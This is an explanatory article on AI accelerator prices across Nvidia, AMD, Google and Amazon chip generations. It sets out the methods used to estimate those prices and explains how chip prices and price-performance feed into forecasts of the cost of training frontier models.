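# AI accelerator prices across chip generations and what they mean for forecasts of training costs

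## How a chip's price enters the cost of training a model

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google and Amazon design their own, called the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Trainium. Companies train large AI models on thousands of these chips at once, and the chips are the largest hardware expense. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that accelerators make up 44% of the average hardware and energy cost of a leading training run. The remainder goes to other server components, networking and electricity. Anyone forecasting the cost of training future models therefore needs to estimate future chip prices.

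Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that release prices doubled roughly every five years between the mid-2000s and 2025, while the chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. Because speed grew faster than price, a newer chip can cost more while each calculation on it costs less. A forecaster who looks only at chip prices would wrongly conclude that calculations are getting more expensive.

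### What a training run consumes

GPUs began as hardware for drawing images. They suit AI because most of the work in AI is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which can be split into many small calculations that the chip's cores do at the same time. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor supply it with data. A generation is a family of accelerators with a common design. Nvidia's recent generations are Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100), Blackwell (the B200 and B300, or GB200 and GB300 in systems that pair them with Nvidia's own CPU) and Rubin. Since Blackwell, Nvidia has joined two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package, which still counts as one accelerator.

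A model is a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the chips run text through the model in small units called tokens, measure how wrong the model's predictions are, and nudge the parameters. The unit of work is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication on numbers with fractional parts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how that research group builds its database of models, has a rule of thumb for the total. Running a token forward through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, and working backward to find the corrections takes about four, so

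total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count toward this figure.

Training is measured in operations rather than chips or days because the number of chips and days needed changes with the hardware, while the number of operations stays nearly the same. The number of operations also affects how capable a model the buyer gets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body of AI developers, names the total number of operations as the main driver of a model's capabilities and recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision.

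FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures speed in operations per second. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A chip has a different peak for each number format (the number of bits that represent each number), and halving the bits typically doubles the speed but loses some precision. No real training run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation, which Epoch AI puts at 30–50% for large runs.

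### Five prices for one chip

"What does an H100 cost?" has at least five answers.

The narrowest measure of a chip's price is the price of the module, the accelerator alone, and "unit price" should mean this. Epoch AI uses $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. These are estimates of what buyers paid, because most accelerators have no single list price. Analysts commonly estimate prices in two ways. One is to calculate the average selling price, which is a seller's revenue from a product divided by the units sold. The other is to start from the bill of materials (the summed cost of parts and assembly) and add the seller's gross margin, the share of the price left after production cost. Price is then cost ÷ (1 − margin), so a chip that costs $5,000 to make and carries a 75% margin sells for $20,000. Google and Amazon have built their chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch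 AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes TPUs and Trainium look cheaper relative to Nvidia's chips, whose price includes Nvidia's profit.

The next cost is the server, which typically combines eight modules with ordinary processors, memory and the switches that link the chips. Cottier and colleagues compared the prices of Nvidia's own-brand servers near release with the price of eight separate GPUs, and found that the server cost 1.64 times as much on average. But Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, put an H100 server at about $190,000, or $23,750 per chip, which is less than Epoch AI's figure for the bare module in the same year. The biggest buyers may get much better terms, or one of the estimates may be off. Either way, the price difference between two buyers or two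 analysts' estimates can be larger than the difference between a module and a server.

With Blackwell, the rack has become a common unit of sale. Nvidia's NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs that works as one machine. Patel and Nishball put the price of the GB200 version at $3.1 million, or about $43,000 per GPU.

In an installed cluster, networking between racks, storage and other items raise the cost of the same GB200 rack to $3.9 million, about $54,000 per GPU, and the cost of the H100 server to $250,000, or $31,250 per GPU. Some writers stop there, while others add the building, the cooling and the electrical plant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $14 billion is for things other than computing hardware.

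The cost per GPU in Nvidia's Rubin generation varies widely depending on whether it covers the chip alone, the rack or the whole site. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* reports Morgan Stanley estimates of $55,000 for one Rubin GPU and $7.8 million for a 72-GPU rack, or about $108,000 per GPU. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, has spoken of up to $47 billion for a one-gigawatt site with up to 3,557 racks, or about $184,000 per GPU. Comparing the chip price for one generation with the site cost per GPU for another could therefore show a threefold increase even if prices had not changed.

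The fifth price is the rental rate, the charge for using one accelerator for one hour. It has to cover the wearing-out of the hardware, electricity, space, staff and usually a profit. It also varies with the length of the contract. The index behind SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which blends short-term quotes with a survey of longer contracts, had the H100 at $2.82 an hour in January 2026. Patel and Nishball's figure for an owner's cost, with no rental margin, was $1.42 in August 2025. (The dates differ, so the gap between the two is not a clean measure of anyone's profit.)

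The four purchase prices are in dollars per chip and the rental rate is in dollars per chip-hour, so converting one to the other means spreading the purchase over time. Acquisition cost is the up-front price of all the hardware in a run, and amortised cost is the part of that value which the run uses up. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the run cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy. Epoch AI's model of data-centre costs sets the annual cost of servers and networking at 0.24 of their purchase price, which covers both wear and the cost of capital. At that rate, the $31,250 H100 costs $7,500 a year, or 86 cents an hour if it is available around the clock. Patel and Nishball's $1.42 also includes power and other running costs, and rests on their own assumptions about financing.

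### The cost identity

With a number of FLOP and a cost per hour, the rest is arithmetic. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

compute cost = chip-hours × cost per chip-hour

The chip's speed enters only in the first line and its price only in the second, so the price alone is not enough to work out the cost of training.

Analysts often use the first line in reverse, to estimate FLOP from hardware. OpenAI reported that training one version of its ImageGPT model took roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100s, an Nvidia GPU from before Ampere. Epoch AI multiplies those days by 86,400 seconds per day, a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, and gets 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

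Training Llama 3 405B took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks, H100s training this model in 16-bit arithmetic reached about 54% utilisation. At that rate the run takes roughly 19 million chip-hours and, at $1.42 per chip-hour, costs about $27 million. Patel and Nishball's own figure is $29.1 million, which is close enough given how rough the six-FLOP rule is. Meta's actual run, on 16,000 H100s, reached only 41% utilisation, which raises the cost to $35 million at the same hourly price.

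Patel and Nishball found that better software alone raised utilisation from 34% to 54% during 2024 on a cluster of 128 H100s training a model the size of GPT-3. That increase cuts the chip-hours needed by more than a third. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak speed, but utilisation in 8-bit was only 39.5% at the end of that year, so the actual speed-up was about 1.5 times.

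The identity covers the computing for one run. Failed attempts, experiments and salaries belong to a fuller cost model.

### From levels to growth

A forecaster usually cares less about one run than about how the cost changes from year to year. Suppose utilisation stays constant, and suppose the cost of a chip-hour moves in proportion to the chip's unit price. Then compute cost is proportional to

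total FLOP × unit price ÷ peak FLOP/s

The last two terms are price-performance turned upside down, since price-performance is computing performance per dollar of purchase price, in a stated number format. Divide one year's cost by the previous year's, and the constants cancel:

growth in cost = growth in training compute ÷ growth in price-performance

Each growth figure is a multiplier, so 2 means a doubling.

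Epoch AI's figures provide a check on this. As of November 2026, *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of leading language models is growing 5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times a year. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.4, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5 for the growth of training costs. The agreement is slightly closer than the data justify, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend only in 2023. The 1.49 figure is also adjusted for inflation, so the result is growth in inflation-adjusted cost. Without the adjustment, chip performance per dollar is growing 1.45 times a year.

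The assumption of proportionality is probably the weaker of the two. The cost of a chip-hour also includes everything around the chip, which can become more expensive independently of the chip itself. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4 million with the GB300 and $7.8 million with Rubin, and that memory accounts for about $2 million of the Rubin rack. When these other costs change this much, the rack or cluster price per accelerator is a better input to the formula than the chip's price.

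### Four ways for a price to move

A hypothetical training job needs 10,000 chips for three months. Each chip runs at 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and costs $30,000, so the hardware costs $300 million. A year later, a developer estimates the cost of the same job with the same deadline and utilisation.

| What happened to the chip | New price | New speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Chips needed | Hardware cost |
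|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price, faster chip | $30,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | $150 million |
| Price up, performance up by more | $45,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 | $180 million |
| Price and performance up together | $60,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | $300 million |
| Price up, chip unchanged | $36,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | $360 million |

A given amount of compute costs more only in the last row, where the price rises but the chip is unchanged. A new chip would have the same effect if its price rose more than its performance. The largest price increase in the table, a doubling, leaves the cost of the job unchanged, while the smallest raises it, so the sticker price alone is a poor guide to the cost of training.

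Over long periods, chip performance has usually risen faster than price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

The third row is also the break-even point for switching to a new chip. Patel and Nishball calculated that a GB200, including running costs, was about 1.6 times as expensive per GPU as an H100, so it had to train at least 1.6 times as fast to justify the switch. When they wrote in August 2025, nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks, whose software and reliability were still immature. A new chip can start in the third row or below it and move up as engineers learn to use it.

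Training can become more expensive even as each calculation gets cheaper, when the developer increases compute faster than price-performance improves. If price-performance doubles in a year, as in the first row, and the developer uses five times the compute, the bill grows 2.5 times. Without the improvement in price-performance, it would grow five times.

The case in the fourth row has also occurred in the rental market. The H100 was more than three years old when the rate for a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand exceeded supply, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At those rates, the 19 million chip-hours of the Llama example would have cost about $32 million in October and $44 million in March.

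## Estimating a price that the seller does not publish

Most accelerators have no list price. Nvidia and AMD negotiate with each large buyer, and the price depends on the order's size and date and the other equipment in it. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro also sell many of the chips inside servers and set their own prices. Epoch AI suspects that Nvidia last gave an official price for a flagship AI product in 2020, when it asked $199,000 for the DGX A100, a server with eight A100s.

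Analysts estimate an average over many private deals, and the result depends on which deals they include. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the H100 a release price of $34,000, while Epoch uses $26,000 for H100s sold in 2025. The four common methods need different inputs and go wrong in different ways, so agreement between two of them is better evidence than a narrow range from one.

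### Revenue divided by units

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had earned $100 billion in revenue from 4 million Hopper chips, an average of $25,000 per chip, excluding sales to China. The revenue figure comes from CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) and the chip count from TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025). CRN printed the count as "four billion", apparently by mistake, since that would make the average price $25.

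Both numbers are round. If $100 billion means between $95 billion and $105 billion, and 4 million means between 3.5 million and 4.5 million, the true average could be from $21,000 to $30,000.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a price near the upper end of the range. The company splits its data-centre revenue into compute and networking, and compute brought in $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI divides each quarter's compute revenue among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia's executives told investors. They said, for example, that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Hopper's total over the years comes to about $126 billion. At $25,000 a chip, that would mean 5 million chips, which is hard to reconcile with the stated 4 million. At $30,000, it would mean 4.2 million.

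Several things could explain the extra $26 billion. Nvidia sells some complete servers, so part of its compute revenue comes from server parts other than GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that such parts made up less than 10% of data-centre revenue, which would cover about half of the gap at most. Compute revenue also includes software and cloud services, at perhaps 1–4%, and the L40, a lower-grade chip that Epoch AI leaves out of its count. One analyst forecast $2–3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, which is also too little to close the gap. Some of the revenue may have come from the A100 or Blackwell, or Huang may have rounded $126 billion down to $100 billion.

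Epoch AI uses both sources to estimate a price of $27,000–35,000 for 2023, $25,000–32,000 for 2024 and $22,000–30,000 for 2025. These estimates are still uncertain by about 15% either way, even though more is disclosed about Hopper than about almost any other accelerator.

An average price can also mislead when the product changes. In 2024 Nvidia began selling the H200, an H100 with 141 GB of HBM instead of 80 GB. The extra memory costs about $1,000, which adds about $4,000 to the selling price if Nvidia takes its usual margin. Nvidia never reported the two chips separately, so the average Hopper price could have held steady while the H100's price fell.

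Estimating a price by dividing revenue by units also requires checking what the seller counts as a unit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, forecast $500 billion of revenue from 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, but small print on his slide shows that Nvidia was counting each die as a GPU. These chips have two dies each, so the forecast was for 10 million accelerators at $50,000 each, a figure that probably includes other equipment in the racks. Treating each die as an accelerator would give $25,000 and wrongly suggest that prices had not changed since Hopper.

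Cambricon, a chip designer in Beijing, publishes its total unit sales every year, but the price of its accelerator, the Siyuan 590, still has to be estimated. In 2024 the company sold about 39,000 chips and earned 1.17 billion yuan from its data-centre segment, or 30,000 yuan per chip. About 14,000 of those chips were small embedded ones that brought in less than 1% of revenue. Epoch AI excludes them and estimates a price of 46,560 yuan ($6,380) for the Siyuan 590.

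The same calculation for 2025 gives 58,760 yuan, a rise of 26%. An average selling price can rise because the customers have changed, even if no individual customer pays more. In 2024 one customer, probably ByteDance, supplied 79% of Cambricon's revenue and could demand a discount. Four new large buyers joined the top five in 2025. The US had also banned exports of Nvidia's H20, a cut-down Hopper chip made for the Chinese market, which left Chinese buyers with fewer alternatives.

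### Production cost and margin

When the seller gives no unit count, an analyst can start from the bill of materials and add the seller's margin. Epoch AI built such a model for the B200 module and gives the cost of the main parts in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

| Part of the B200 | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two processor dies | $17,000 per wafer, 40–70% of dies work | $900 |
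| HBM | 192 GB at $14–17 per GB | $2,900 |
| Packaging | Nvidia's share of packaging revenue, divided by chips | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | 65–95% of packages work | $1,000 |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and tests | Remainder of the total | $500 |
| Total | | $6,400 |

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, makes processor dies on round silicon wafers. The B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Some dies on every wafer are defective, and Epoch AI considers 60% the most likely yield, which is the share of dies that work. If a wafer costs $17,000 and each working die costs $450, a wafer produces about 38 working dies. At a 60% yield, this implies that about 63 dies fit on a wafer.

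Memory is simpler, since 192 GB at $15 comes to $2,880. That is three times the cost of the processor dies.

TSMC then mounts the dies and memory stacks on a common base, in a process called CoWoS. This step has no public price, so Epoch AI estimates it from TSMC's total revenue from advanced packaging. It multiplies that revenue by the fraction that comes from CoWoS (70–85%) and by Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity (63–70%), raising that share by up to 30% because Nvidia's packages are probably more expensive than average. It then divides the result by 4.5–5 million Blackwell chips.

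If a package fails its test, TSMC cannot recover the dies and memory inside, which are worth about $3,800. With an 80% packaging yield, the dies and memory cost $3,800 ÷ 0.8 = $4,750 per working package, so failures add $950. They would add only $200 at a 95% yield and about $2,050 at 65%. Epoch AI does not apply this correction to the packaging fee, because that fee is TSMC's revenue divided by the number of working packages, which already accounts for failures.

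Epoch AI combines these uncertainties using Monte Carlo sampling. A program draws a value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, adds up the parts, and repeats this many times. The results centre on $6,400, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300. This is narrower than the range from combining the extremes of every input, because a draw with a poor yield often has cheap memory or some other saving. The range also leaves out uncertainty in inputs that are held fixed, such as the wafer price, which is $17,000 in every draw. Epoch AI's later model of chip components uses about $17,500 for this family of wafers, which raises the estimated cost, and assumes that packaging yields have improved, which lowers it.

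The margin affects the estimated price more than the production cost does. At a 75% margin, the price is four times the cost, or $25,600. At 80% it is five times the cost, or $32,000, and at 85% it is $42,700. Each five-point increase in the margin raises the price by at least 25%, while moving the production cost to the top of its range raises it by only 14%.

Nvidia's published company-wide gross margin, around 73–75%, is too low to use for estimating the H200's price. Epoch AI puts the H200's production cost at $3,480, so a 75% margin implies a price of about $13,900, little more than half of what buyers paid. A price of $25,000 implies a margin of 86%. This is consistent with *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024), which puts the H100's margin above 85%. The company-wide figure is lower probably because Nvidia earns lower margins on the other components in its servers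 and racks.

Epoch AI calculated the 80% margin for the B200 from reported prices of $30,000–40,000, so using that margin to derive the B200's price is circular. A bill of materials is therefore more useful for checking a price from another source, or for estimating how extra memory will affect a price, than for finding the price itself.

### System price divided by chips

Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside NVL72 racks, and analysts know more about the price of a rack than of a chip. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates of $3.2–3.5 million for the GB200 version, depending on the buyer, or about $44,000–49,000 for each of the 72 GPUs. HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or about $36,000 per GPU.

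Part of this money pays for the switches and cables that join the 72 GPUs. Nvidia doesn't say how much, but networking made up 18% of its data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2025. Since Nvidia also sells networking equipment outside the racks, 18% is a rough upper limit for the rack's share. Subtracting 18% from SemiAnalysis' figures leaves $36,000–40,000 per GPU. Some racks also contain ordinary parts that server makers buy elsewhere, so Nvidia doesn't receive that money. Epoch AI considers $35,000–40,000 reasonable and widens the range to $33,000–42,000 to be safe.

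HSBC estimated a price of $60,000–70,000 for Nvidia's GB200, which combines two GPUs with one Grace CPU. That gives $30,000–35,000 per GPU, slightly more than the price of a bare module because it includes half a CPU. For the B200 alone, $30,000–40,000 is a fair range, and the production cost supports the lower half.

An analyst who knows the price of one chip can estimate the price of a similar chip from the differences between them. The GB300 has about 100 GB more HBM per GPU than the GB200. If HBM costs $15 per GB and the seller earns a 75% margin, the extra memory adds $6,000 to the price, or somewhat under 20%. HSBC's price estimates for racks of the two chips differ by about 15%. Epoch AI uses a premium of 10–20%, which gives $38,000–49,000 for a GB300.

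Estimating a GPU's price from a rack's price requires deducting the cost of the other parts in that particular rack. Morgan Stanley estimated the price of the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack at $7.8 million. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports a later estimate of $9.1 million from the research firm Bernstein. Both firms put the Rubin GPU at $55,000, but Bernstein assumes more expensive memory. An analyst who divided each total by 72 and deducted the same percentage for other parts would wrongly conclude that the GPU's price had risen by 17%.

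Bernstein's breakdown also lists HBM separately, at $1.09 million per rack, or about $15,000 per GPU. Its $55,000 figure therefore seems to leave out the memory on the module. With the memory included, the accelerator would cost about $70,000.

### Statements, leaks and quotes

Before a chip ships, there may be little evidence of its price beyond what people say. In March 2024, months before Blackwell went on sale, Huang held up a B200 and said it would cost "30, 40 thousand dollars". An executive knows the intended price, but may have reasons to overstate or understate it and may not say what it includes. The rack method later gave a similar estimate for the B200.

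Leaks often come from suppliers. According to the newsletter The Signal, server makers told the technology news site The Information that Nvidia was raising the prices of its Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems by about 17%, and that a Vera Rubin rack would cost nearly $8 million. Without the increase, the rack would cost about $6.8 million, close to the $7 million that a source gave Tom's Hardware in March 2026. The agreement gives both figures some support, but they may come from the same few companies, or from people who talk to them. Figures also change as they pass from one outlet to another. For example, the Tom's Hardware article on Morgan Stanley's estimates gives the price of a Rubin GPU as $50,000 in its headline and $55,000 in its text.

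Public price listings tend to be higher than what large buyers pay. In a small set of listings that Epoch AI collected, H100 servers cost about $35,000 per GPU, with no clear trend over time. But the price for large buyers fell. In September 2024 the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia was selling H100s to them for $20,000–23,000 after a recent cut. A forecaster who relied on listings would have overstated the price by half and missed the fall. Prices for AMD's MI300X vary similarly. Epoch AI puts them at $10,000–15,000, with Microsoft paying about $10,000.

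Press reports can also be unclear about what a price covers. In March 2024, CNBC reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 for an H100 without separating chips from servers, and that difference could account for most of the range.

### Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves

Google designs the architecture of its TPUs and buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the price.

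Broadcom reported about $20 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors in 2025. Custom accelerators made up roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google. But Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so the price cannot be calculated from revenue alone. Epoch AI derives the price from production cost and Broadcom's margin, then uses the revenue to estimate how many chips Google bought.

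For the TPU v7, which entered production in 2025, Epoch AI estimates a manufacturing cost of $4,600–5,500 and a margin of 50–65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin. Sampling over all the inputs gives a median price of $12,000 and a range of $9,800–14,700.

There is little evidence on Broadcom's margin. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall figure, then about 75%. The bank UBS estimated 55%. In 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45–50% and hinted at a figure nearer 60–65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to produce would cost Google $20,000 at a 75% margin and $9,100 at 45%.

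One research firm's price estimates for three earlier TPUs are close to Epoch AI's medians of $2,700 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,100 for the v6e. The firm put the v7 at $8,000, but The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000.

Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is also becoming harder to isolate. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, and of TPUs for Anthropic. But SemiAnalysis reports that Google has begun selling TPU systems to outside customers, so the TPU may soon have a market price.

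The price estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 is based on even less evidence. Epoch AI uses about $4,000, from a single SemiAnalysis estimate of Amazon's cost per chip. This is plausible given that the B200, a more complex chip with twice the memory, costs about $6,400 to make. Amazon also does much of the design work in-house through Annapurna Labs, which it acquired, and its outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less on Trainium than Broadcom does on TPUs.

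Both figures are procurement costs and include no profit for Google or Amazon. If Amazon sold Trainium2, which costs it $4,000, at a 75% gross margin, the price would be $16,000. Procurement cost is the right input for forecasting what Google or Amazon will spend on their own training runs, but it is too low, possibly by a large factor, for a developer that buys or rents these chips.

### Checking estimates against disclosures

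Estimated prices can be checked when a company discloses how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI divided Nvidia's revenue by its own price estimates and got 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding Hopper versions made for China. The figures from Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, were 4 million Hopper chips and, after converting dies to chips, 3 million Blackwell chips.

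The Blackwell count is about 15% too low. If the price estimates alone caused the error, they are about 15% too high, and the GB200 estimate should be about $31,000 instead of $37,000. Epoch AI may also have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, which would explain why its Hopper count is slightly high. The error could also come from pricing every Blackwell chip as a GB200 or GB300, although Nvidia sells cheaper versions. These explanations are hard to separate from outside Nvidia.

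The close match for Hopper is not an independent test of Epoch AI's price estimates, because Epoch AI sensibly used Nvidia's disclosure to help set them. In January 2026 Epoch AI found an error in its code that had made its Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Correcting the error raised the estimated number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had started.

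A better test of the production-cost method comes from Nvidia's 2025 write-off of $1.9 billion of H20 chips after the export ban. Companies record inventory at what it cost them to make, so Epoch AI divided the write-off by its estimate of the H20's production cost and got 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports gave. This supports the method's cost estimate, but it doesn't show what margin Nvidia earns.

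Epoch AI initially estimated the number of Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million, using satellite images of data centres and analysts' assumptions about how much of Amazon's fleet those data centres held. In its January 2026 data, it said it was relatively confident that the total exceeded 2 million. In February, Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million. The initial estimate was about 1.8 times that number, so any spending estimate based on it was too high by the same factor. At $4,000 per chip, the correction lowers estimated spending from $10 billion to $5.6 billion. The disclosure did not show whether the $4,000 figure was right.

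Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database gives 90% intervals for most of its chip counts, typically a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. The database gives no intervals for total spending, so users have to estimate the uncertainty in price themselves.

### Grading an analyst's figure

1. Establish what the price covers: the module, the server or the rack, with or without networking and memory. Establish also whether it is a market price or a procurement cost. Without this, the figure is unusable.
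2. Find the date, the type of buyer, and whether the price comes from actual sales or from a plan.
3. Trace the figure to its origin. Five articles that repeat one analyst are one source.
4. Derive the price again by a method that shares no inputs with the first. A margin that someone calculated from the price does not count.
5. Multiply the price by the number of chips sold and compare the result with the seller's revenue.

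A figure that passes all five steps gets an A, and 15% either way is a reasonable allowance for error. The H100's price meets this standard, and the GB200's nearly does. If two methods agree but there is no disclosure to check them against, as with the TPU v7, a B and an allowance of 30% seem about right. A figure that comes from one source or depends on a margin taken from elsewhere, such as Trainium2's $4,000, gets a C, and the true price could be 50% higher or a third lower.

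The $55,000 price for a Rubin GPU is an estimate. Two firms give the same number, but they may have gotten it from the same source, and at least one seems to leave out the cost of memory. Both published their figures before Rubin was shipping in volume.

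## What each generation has sold for

In 2016 Nvidia's best data-centre GPU, the P100, cost between $5,000 and $10,000. The Rubin GPU that Nvidia began shipping in volume in 2026 probably costs $60,000 to $70,000. The evidence for the generations in between varies widely in quality, and the two oldest prices have to be partly reconstructed.

Nvidia still published list prices for its servers when the P100 and V100 came out. It asked $129,000 for a DGX-1 with eight P100s in 2016, and $149,000 for one with eight V100s in 2017. Cottier and colleagues found that a server costs 1.64 times as much as its GPUs, so dividing each price by eight and then by 1.64 gives $9,800 for a P100 and $11,400 for a V100. The low end of the P100's range comes from Epoch AI's estimate that a GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as a P100 did, after adjusting for inflation. The server method also gives $15,200 for the A100,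 which is at the top of Epoch AI's range, so $11,400 is probably a ceiling for the V100.

The $55,000 estimate for Rubin apparently leaves out its HBM. Adding the memory raises it to about $70,000 at the HBM prices Bernstein assumes, or about $60,000 at Bank of America's, which Mujtaba (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*.

The constant prices below are in 2025 dollars, converted with the US consumer price index. A 2016 dollar counts as $1.34 and a 2023 dollar as $1.06. The 2026 row assumes 3% inflation.

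| Accelerator | Year of price | Unit price | In 2025 dollars | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | $5,200–9,800 | $7,000–13,000 | Derived from a price ratio and a server's list price | Epoch AI, Nvidia |
| V100 | 2017 | Up to $11,400 | Up to $15,000 | Derived from a server's list price | Nvidia |
| A100 | 2022–23 | $10,000–15,000 | $11,000–16,000 | Estimated average selling price | Epoch AI |
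| H100 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $29,000–37,000 | Estimated average selling price | Epoch AI |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $22,000–30,000 | Estimated average selling price | Epoch AI |
| B200 | 2024 | $30,000–40,000 | $31,000–41,000 | Chief executive's forecast | Nvidia |
| GB200 | 2025 | $33,000–42,000 | $33,000–42,000 | Rack price less other parts | Epoch AI |
| GB300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $38,000–49,000 | GB200 price plus a premium | Epoch AI |
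| Rubin | 2026 | $55,000 without HBM, $60,000–70,000 with it | $53,000, or $58,000–68,000 | Analysts' forecasts | Morgan Stanley, Bernstein |
| AMD MI300X | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $10,000–15,000 | Press reports and analysts' estimates | Epoch AI |

Prices have risen unevenly. At the midpoint of each range, in constant dollars, the H100 cost about 2.5 times as much as the A100, while the GB200 cost only about 14% more than the H100. Timing exaggerates the first increase, because the A100 estimates date from the end of that chip's life and the H100 estimate from a year of shortage. But even compared with the $15,200 derived from the A100's 2020 server price, the H100 was about 1.7 times as expensive after inflation.

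In 2024, AMD charged less than half as much for the MI300X as Nvidia did for its Hopper chips. AMD's best chip of 2025, the MI355X, is 12% faster on paper than Nvidia's B300 at 16-bit arithmetic, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The MI355X has no public list price, so it is hard to tell whether AMD still offers such a large discount.

### The trend since 2007

A table with one row per generation is a poor basis for a growth rate, since the answer depends on which two rows the forecaster picks. Del Sozzo and colleagues used a regression instead. They listed 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, looked for the release price of each, and fitted an exponential curve:

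price = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, which ordinary least squares can estimate. The annual growth rate is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β.

In a regression on all the GPUs with a known price, prices rose 14.8% a year. In the same regression on a smaller group of 18, made up of the fastest GPUs of each year, they rose 22.7% a year, doubling every 3.4 years. These rates are nominal. US consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year over the period, so the real rates are roughly 12% and 20%.

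A forecaster of frontier training costs should normally use the higher rate, because frontier developers buy the fastest chips. The lower rate averages over everything Nvidia sells to data centres, including small cards for running trained AI models, and gives each chip equal weight regardless of how many units Nvidia sold. It also fits its data much less closely, since release date explains 54% of the variation in log prices across the whole range, compared with 97% among the top chips.

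The 97% figure makes the next chip's price look more predictable than it is. Prices in the top group run from $1,300 to $55,000, and over a range that wide, a line can fit very well and still miss a typical chip's price by roughly 20%.

The prices are the weakest part of the study, as the team acknowledges. It found prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs, mostly in online hardware databases, and a GPU without a published price could not enter the top group. The team says a release price for these chips is more a theoretical notion than a published number. It approximated the B300's price from that of an eight-GPU system. The $55,000 at the top of the range seems to be that approximation, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate of $38,000–49,000 for the GB300.

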